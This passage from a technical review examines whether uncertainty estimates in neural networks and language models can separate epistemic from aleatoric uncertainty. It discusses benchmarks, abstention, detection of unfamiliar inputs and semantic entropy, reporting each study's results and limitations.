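On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passes both its requirements. The aleatoric estimate follows label noise almost perfectly, but it fails because it changes with dataset size nearly as consistently. The choice of formula also mattered. When de Jong and colleagues replaced mutual information, the epistemic estimate's term for label noise rose from 0.015 to 0.687 with pairwise divergence and to 0.635 with a variance measure.

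The aleatoric estimate does not change in a consistent direction as the dataset grows. It rose in the from-scratch CIFAR-10 experiment, but fell for most methods when Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the dataset-size experiment on CIFAR-10. Their deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 with 10% of the data to 0.084 with all of it, while its epistemic estimate fell from 0.161 to 0.037.

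The length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues made more passes through the smaller datasets to give every network a similar amount of training. When they kept the number of passes fixed in a toy problem, the networks with little data learned an overly simple boundary between the classes, and the aleatoric estimate was higher. So a lack of data can raise or lower the aleatoric estimate, depending on the training schedule.

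### What the two experiments can miss

The ImageNet result is encouraging for epistemic estimates, but it rests on a single run with three networks and four settings per experiment. With only four points, a measured correlation of 0.015 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.96 to 0.96 if the points were a random sample. Averaging over a large test set makes each point more reliable than this range suggests, but an estimate that rises and then falls can also produce a near-zero correlation. Correlation also ignores the size of a change, so an estimate that drifts steadily by 1% fails the test as badly as one that doubles.

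It is also debatable whether epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when labels become noisier, because a model learns less from noisy data. Suppose someone tosses two coins 100 times each, and one lands heads 50 times and the other 90 times. The plausible values for the first coin's probability of heads have a standard deviation of about 0.05, against 0.03 for the second, so a variance measure gives the first, noisier coin more epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information, which the entropy formula uses as its measure of epistemic uncertainty, is about 0.007 bits for both. Requiring epistemic uncertainty to stay the same therefore suits the entropy formula better than a variance measure, which could be correct and still fail the test.

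The most important limitation is that the experiments compare averages across training runs, whereas the correlation test compares individual photos within one trained model. The two ImageNet results can therefore both be true. Shuffling labels might leave the average epistemic estimate unchanged even if the most ambiguous photos get the highest epistemic scores in every run. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test does not guarantee separation for individual inputs. A system needs that separation to choose between calling a human and taking a new picture.

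### Pretrained networks

Pretrained networks do much worse (last column of the table). Their UDE of 0.545 is higher than the 0.5 that comes from reporting the same number for both uncertainties. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may also have affected the 2024 benchmark, which used a pretrained network for ImageNet.

But the pretrained ensemble also had three members, all starting from the same weights, while the from-scratch ensemble had ten smaller networks with different starting weights. Members that start from the same weights are likely to disagree less, even if pretraining itself does no harm.

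Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a similar gap with a different method. They shuffled 10% to 50% of the training labels and measured the percentage change in the epistemic estimate for each 1% change in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means the epistemic estimate does not change, and 1 means both change by the same percentage. For networks trained in full on CIFAR-10, the ratio for mutual information was at most 0.04. For a frozen pretrained network with a new final layer, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83.

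Toure and Stephens conclude that the high correlations in the 2024 benchmark are due as much to the training regime as to the formula. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training regime, because the frozen network also had a different architecture. It also doesn't test whether the aleatoric estimate responds to a lack of data, the requirement that the ImageNet ensemble failed.

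The benchmark's CIFAR-10 experiment is a bigger problem for this explanation. Its networks were trained from scratch, and eleven of the twelve methods still had correlations of at least 0.88. Pretraining may make the estimates harder to separate, but it can't be the main cause of the correlations.

### Data with known uncertainty

The obvious way to settle these arguments is to use data whose true uncertainties are known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, did this for regression, where the target is a number instead of a class, in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026).

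They took the inputs from 13 real tabular datasets and replaced the targets with artificial ones. For each task, they chose a distribution over possible functions, drew one function from it as the truth, and added noise of a known size. They then updated that distribution on the training data. The updated distribution gives the correct weight for each function that a learner should still consider plausible, and it does not depend on the method under test.

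For squared error, the expected loss of a prediction $\hat{a}$ then splits into three known parts:

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{v}_{\text{spread of plausible functions}} + \underbrace{(\hat{a} - m)^2}_{\text{gap from their mean}}$$

Suppose the noise, which is the aleatoric uncertainty, has a variance of 1. At some input, the plausible functions have a mean $m$ of 10 and a variance $v$ of 4, and the model predicts 13. Wizgall and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty mainly as the expected excess loss, which is 4 + (13 − 10)² = 13. A common Bayesian definition includes only the variance of the plausible functions, which is 4. Another definition uses only the model's actual squared error relative to the true function. If the true value is 12, that error is 1, though the learner cannot know this.

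They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, repeating each ten times. The estimates' average rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two most accurate methods both used Gaussian processes, which become less certain as inputs get further from the training data. Every method's epistemic estimate agreed better with the spread of plausible functions than with the expected excess loss, so the estimates largely miss the model's own systematic errors.

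Wizgall and colleagues measure separation by taking the rank correlation between a method's two estimates and subtracting the correlation between the true uncertainties. The difference, which they call *excess entanglement*, accounts for the correlation that is expected anyway. With epistemic uncertainty defined as spread, the true correlation averaged 0.42, while a deep ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36. The ensemble's estimates were, if anything, slightly less correlated than they should have been.

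| Method | Correlation between estimates | Excess over truth (spread) | Excess over truth (expected excess loss) | Excess over truth (actual error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | -0.07 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| Network with Gaussian process output (SNGP-Het) | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.44 |
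| Boosted trees (NGBoost-NIG) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +0.85 |

The authors conclude that excess entanglement is less severe than earlier work suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty is defined as spread. That condition matters, because under the definition they prefer, every method in the table has positive excess, including the deep ensemble.

Low excess entanglement also doesn't mean the estimates are good. SNGP-Het has more of it than the deep ensemble but is one of the two most accurate methods. Random error lowers the correlation between two estimates, so a deep ensemble with noisy estimates could mix the two kinds of uncertainty and still end up near the true correlation.

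These results do not overturn the ImageNet ones. The true correlation of 0.42 comes from the functions, noise and training samples that Wizgall and colleagues chose, so its closeness to the 0.45 estimated for ImageNet is probably a coincidence. The datasets had between 4 and 21 input columns, and the networks were small. Regression may also be an easier case, because a network can predict the target and the size of the noise as separate outputs. In classification, the entropy formula computes both estimates from the same class probabilities, with the faults described earlier. The raw correlations also differ widely, at 0.36 for the deep ensemble on tabular data and at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet. Wizgall and colleagues leave classification to future work, so nobody has yet measured excess entanglement against known uncertainties on a dataset like ImageNet.

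## Choosing an estimate that shows when a model does not know

Nobody knows the true uncertainties of the inputs a system receives in use, so developers have to judge an estimate by how well it performs a particular task. The best estimate differs between tasks, and it is often not the one whose name seems to fit.

### Declining to answer

Mucsányi and colleagues tested abstention by ranking the ImageNet test photos by uncertainty and removing the most uncertain ones first. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining photos over every share removed, from 0% to 100%, which gives the area under the accuracy curve. Their ordinary network was right on 78.5% of the photos. At that accuracy, a random uncertainty score would get about 0.785, and a perfect one, which rates every wrong prediction as more uncertain than every right one, would get about 0.975.

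Every method except Mahalanobis distance scored above 0.91, and only a few beat the ordinary network. Scores could still rise toward 0.975, but the more elaborate methods mostly fail to raise them. Total uncertainty from a single network is therefore a reasonable default for abstention. Mahalanobis distance did badly because it measures how unfamiliar a photo is, which does little to predict errors on familiar photos.

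A method can also be a poor choice even if its uncertainty estimates identify its errors well. Evidential networks were the best at ranking their wrong predictions as more uncertain than their right ones, but they made more errors, so their abstention scores were lower.

Abstention scores on clean photos might not carry over to worse conditions. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photos increasingly severely, accuracy fell below 25%, but the uncertainty scores remained almost as good at ranking errors. On CIFAR-10, the ranking got worse along with the accuracy. Even with a stable ranking, a system that rejects a fixed share of its inputs can still be wrong most of the time. If only 25% of its predictions are right, rejecting 10% of them leaves an accuracy of 28% at best. The system needs a threshold on the uncertainty score, so that it rejects more when conditions get worse.

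### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Epistemic estimates should have an advantage at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues mixed clean ImageNet photos with corrupted ones. The corruption, at the second of five levels, lowered accuracy by 27%. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random corrupted photo gets a higher score than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

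When Mucsányi and colleagues split total uncertainty with the entropy formula, the aleatoric part almost always detected corrupted photos better than the epistemic part. They see this as another consequence of the two estimates being entangled. The choice of test probably contributes too, because corruption removes information from a photo as well as making it unfamiliar, so a higher aleatoric score may be correct. They trust the human labels only up to the second level of corruption, because stronger corruption might change what people see in the photo.

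Mahalanobis distance did best at the second level of corruption, but its training had included that level. Deep and shallow ensembles overtook it at the third level, and it did worse than the ordinary network at the fourth and fifth. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty also compares a photo's features with those of the training data, but it was not trained on corrupted photos. It came last at the second level, with 0.675. This suggests that much of the Mahalanobis method's lead came from training on the kind of corruption used in the test.

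Wizgall and colleagues found that results on wine measurements depended on the test in a similar way. They trained their 17 methods on white wines and used each method's epistemic estimate to tell red wines from white wines held out of training. Most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines, so they repeated the test with red and white wines at matching distances from the training data.

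| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched distance |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Gaussian process (VLGP) | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Network with Gaussian process output (SNGP-Het) | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

With all the wines, the methods ranked in much the same order as they did by accuracy against known epistemic uncertainty. Agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's W) was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no association. After matching, agreement fell to between 0.49 and 0.64, and VLGP and SNGP-Het, which had given the most accurate estimates, were barely better than guessing.

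Detecting whether an input came from another source is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the model has left to learn about the answer. If red wines followed the same rules as white ones, a model trained on white wines could predict the quality of red wines well even though they were new to it. This only partly explains the poor results of the two Gaussian process methods. The reference model's uncertainty was higher for the matched red wines, so an accurate estimate should have risen somewhat.

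As Wizgall and colleagues accept, someone who only wants a detector can still choose one by its detection score. But they should test it on several kinds of unfamiliar input, including some close to the training data.

### Detecting ambiguous inputs

No method stood out at predicting how much people disagree about an ImageNet photo, and almost all had the correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 mentioned earlier. The epistemic part of the entropy formula also did notably well at this task, which is a bad sign for using it to find unfamiliar objects. Developers also can't safely choose a method by testing on a small dataset, because the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5 on nine of thirteen tasks.

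A more direct approach is to train a model on human disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this with a text classifier called CREDENCE. The classifier first predicts attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Several small predictors estimate each attribute, and the epistemic estimate is how much their predictions differ. A separate output learns to predict how much the annotators disagreed.

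On restaurant reviews, this output had a correlation of 0.742 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.345 for a deep ensemble. The advantage was smaller for hate speech (0.412 against 0.267) and emotions (0.183 against 0.112). A standard ensemble is not trained on the annotators' disagreement, so the comparison mostly shows the value of the extra labels. These labels are expensive because several people have to annotate each text.

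### Using a separate method for each kind

Mucsányi and colleagues advise combining separate methods, as they did with Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's entropy. Anything that flattens the class probabilities can raise both of the entropy formula's estimates, but estimates from different parts of a network can vary more independently.

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this idea. The network uses 45 days of data on weather, vegetation and other conditions to predict whether a wildfire will start the next day in a given square kilometre of the Mediterranean region. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the researchers sample different settings of the network's weights and measure how much the predictions vary. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, they have the network predict how noisy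 its class scores are, then measure how much the predictions vary when they add that noise.

They tested total uncertainty by discarding the most uncertain 20% of forecasts. With their best-performing method of sampling weights, the average loss fell by 0.33 with the aleatoric part and by 0.29 without it. With a deep ensemble, it fell by 0.31 with the aleatoric part and by 0.34 without it. So modelling both kinds of uncertainty didn't reliably improve abstention.

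Varying the forecast horizon gives better evidence for the split. As Kondylatos and colleagues extended the forecasts from one day to ten, the aleatoric estimate grew and the epistemic one stayed about the same. One would hope for this result, since older weather data reveal less about the day of the fire, while the number of training examples need not change. But like the experiments on dataset size and label noise, this experiment can't show that the estimates are separate for an individual forecast.

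They also report that the two estimates were largely redundant in easy cases and complementary in hard ones. The redundancy is partly arithmetic, because the estimates add up to the total and both must be small when the total is small. The result still suggests that the split is most useful for inputs a system has already flagged as uncertain.

### Language models and questions with several answers

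Language models produce text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so the usual approach is to ask the model the same question many times and group its answers by meaning. The entropy over these groups is called semantic entropy. High semantic entropy is a sign of ignorance when the question has one right answer, but when there are several, a model that knows them all may also vary its answers.

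Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured how much this matters. They took two existing sets of questions with several answers and estimated each answer's probability from how often Wikipedia states it. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the estimates were 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the model's own.

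They tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where guessing gives 0.5. TriviaQA questions have a single answer.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
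| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked the models' epistemic uncertainty backwards.

These near-random scores don't prove that uncertainty is useless for predicting whether an answer is right, because they depend on an odd definition of ignorance. They treat a model as ignorant to the extent that its probabilities differ from the frequencies in Wikipedia. Suppose a model answers "fuel" 98% of the time and "heat" or "oxygen" 1% each. It is always right, but its epistemic uncertainty is 2.7 bits. A model that gives equal probability to the three right answers and one wrong one is wrong a quarter of the time, but its epistemic uncertainty is only 0.4 bits. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

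Studies that do look at right and wrong answers find a milder version of the problem. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original questions behind MAQA\*, found that uncertainty scores got worse at identifying errors when questions had several answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that this happens because several valid answers raise the uncertainty of correct responses, so their scores overlap more with those of incorrect ones. A system that abstains when uncertainty is high would then refuse questions it can answer.

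Vague questions cause the opposite error. A model asked "Who won the championship in 2024?" may settle on one sport and answer consistently. *Why Don't You Know?* found that uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models got wrong, so a system could easily miss the ambiguity. The sensible response is to ask the user what they meant.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes a way to find such questions. The method generates several clarified versions of a question and treats disagreement between their answers as aleatoric uncertainty, whereas disagreement within a deep ensemble counts as epistemic. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that the answers also depend on the model's knowledge. A model with no knowledge of sport might name a different winner each time, which would make the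 question look more ambiguous than it is. The paper recommends measuring the variety of interpretations and ignoring the answers.

### What a single prediction cannot show

Tomov and colleagues also prove that no score computed from a single predicted distribution can reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Any prediction over $K$ answers could match the true probabilities exactly, in which case epistemic uncertainty is zero. But the only right answer could instead be the one the model considered least likely. The model gave that answer a probability of at most $1/K$, so epistemic uncertainty would be at least $\log K$. Any score computed from the prediction would be the same in both cases.

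For example, someone who speaks no Swahili gives each option a probability of 0.5 for both the coin and the Swahili word. This prediction is exactly right for the coin and 1 bit away from the truth for the word.

The proof assumes that the true probabilities could be anything. If instead every question has a single right answer, epistemic uncertainty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. A model that gives no answer a probability above 0.25 therefore has at least 2 bits of epistemic uncertainty. This explains why semantic entropy does well on TriviaQA. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the model could be confident and wrong, though Tomov and colleagues show that this is unlikely for a model that has a low average loss and is often confident. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues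 that these confident errors are the main danger, since most current scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are true.

The argument is much weaker for ensembles, which provide several predictions, than for a single prediction. Tomov and colleagues point out that if each member is certain of a different answer, the average could still match the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty would be zero despite maximum disagreement. But this conclusion depends on their definition of epistemic uncertainty as the model's actual error, which the model can't observe. If epistemic uncertainty means what the learner still doesn't know, the members' disagreement is a reasonable sign of it, even when their average happens to be right. The example therefore shows only that disagreement gives no guarantee about the error.

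### Adding information during training

One way around the proof is to collect more than one label per input. Tomov and colleagues point to methods that train models on joint distributions, such as the distribution of two answers to the same question. For two tosses of a fair coin, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 0.25. For two translations of "kichwa", someone who speaks no Swahili should give 0.5 to "head, head" and 0.5 to "tail, tail", because the translations will agree. Each single answer has a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but the probabilities of the pairs show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of knowledge.

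Another way is to give the model separate training signals. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal for whether a question is ambiguous makes uncertainty scores better at predicting errors, but its models need training questions labeled for ambiguity.

In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) train two separate outputs on top of a fixed language model. One predicts how ambiguous a text is, and the other predicts how large the model's error will be. Across five text datasets, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. The low correlation is partly due to a penalty that discourages correlation during training. Without the penalty, the correlation on restaurant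 reviews was still low, at 0.12 to 0.23.

They also tested error detection on MAQA\*. From the least to the most ambiguous questions, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.65 with their method and from 0.74 to 0.52 with semantic entropy. This is the best sign that the approach helps, because the epistemic estimate still detects errors when questions are ambiguous. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with question ambiguity, against 0.25 for a deep ensemble. However, the paper describes the Wikipedia-based ambiguity values both as a training signal and as an independent check, so it is unclear how much the 0.45 correlation proves.

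Mukherjee and colleagues then used the two estimates to choose an action for each question. The system marks a question for more data when only epistemic uncertainty is high, marks it for a human when only aleatoric uncertainty is high, and abstains when both are high. Semantic entropy left few questions in the first two groups, while the new method spread questions almost evenly across the groups. But any two uncorrelated scores would do the same if each were split near the middle. With the new method, the model was right on 66% of the questions marked for more data and 83% of those marked for a human. The gap was similar with semantic entropy, at 61% and 79%. These figures don't show whether more data or a human would have helped with the questions marked for them.
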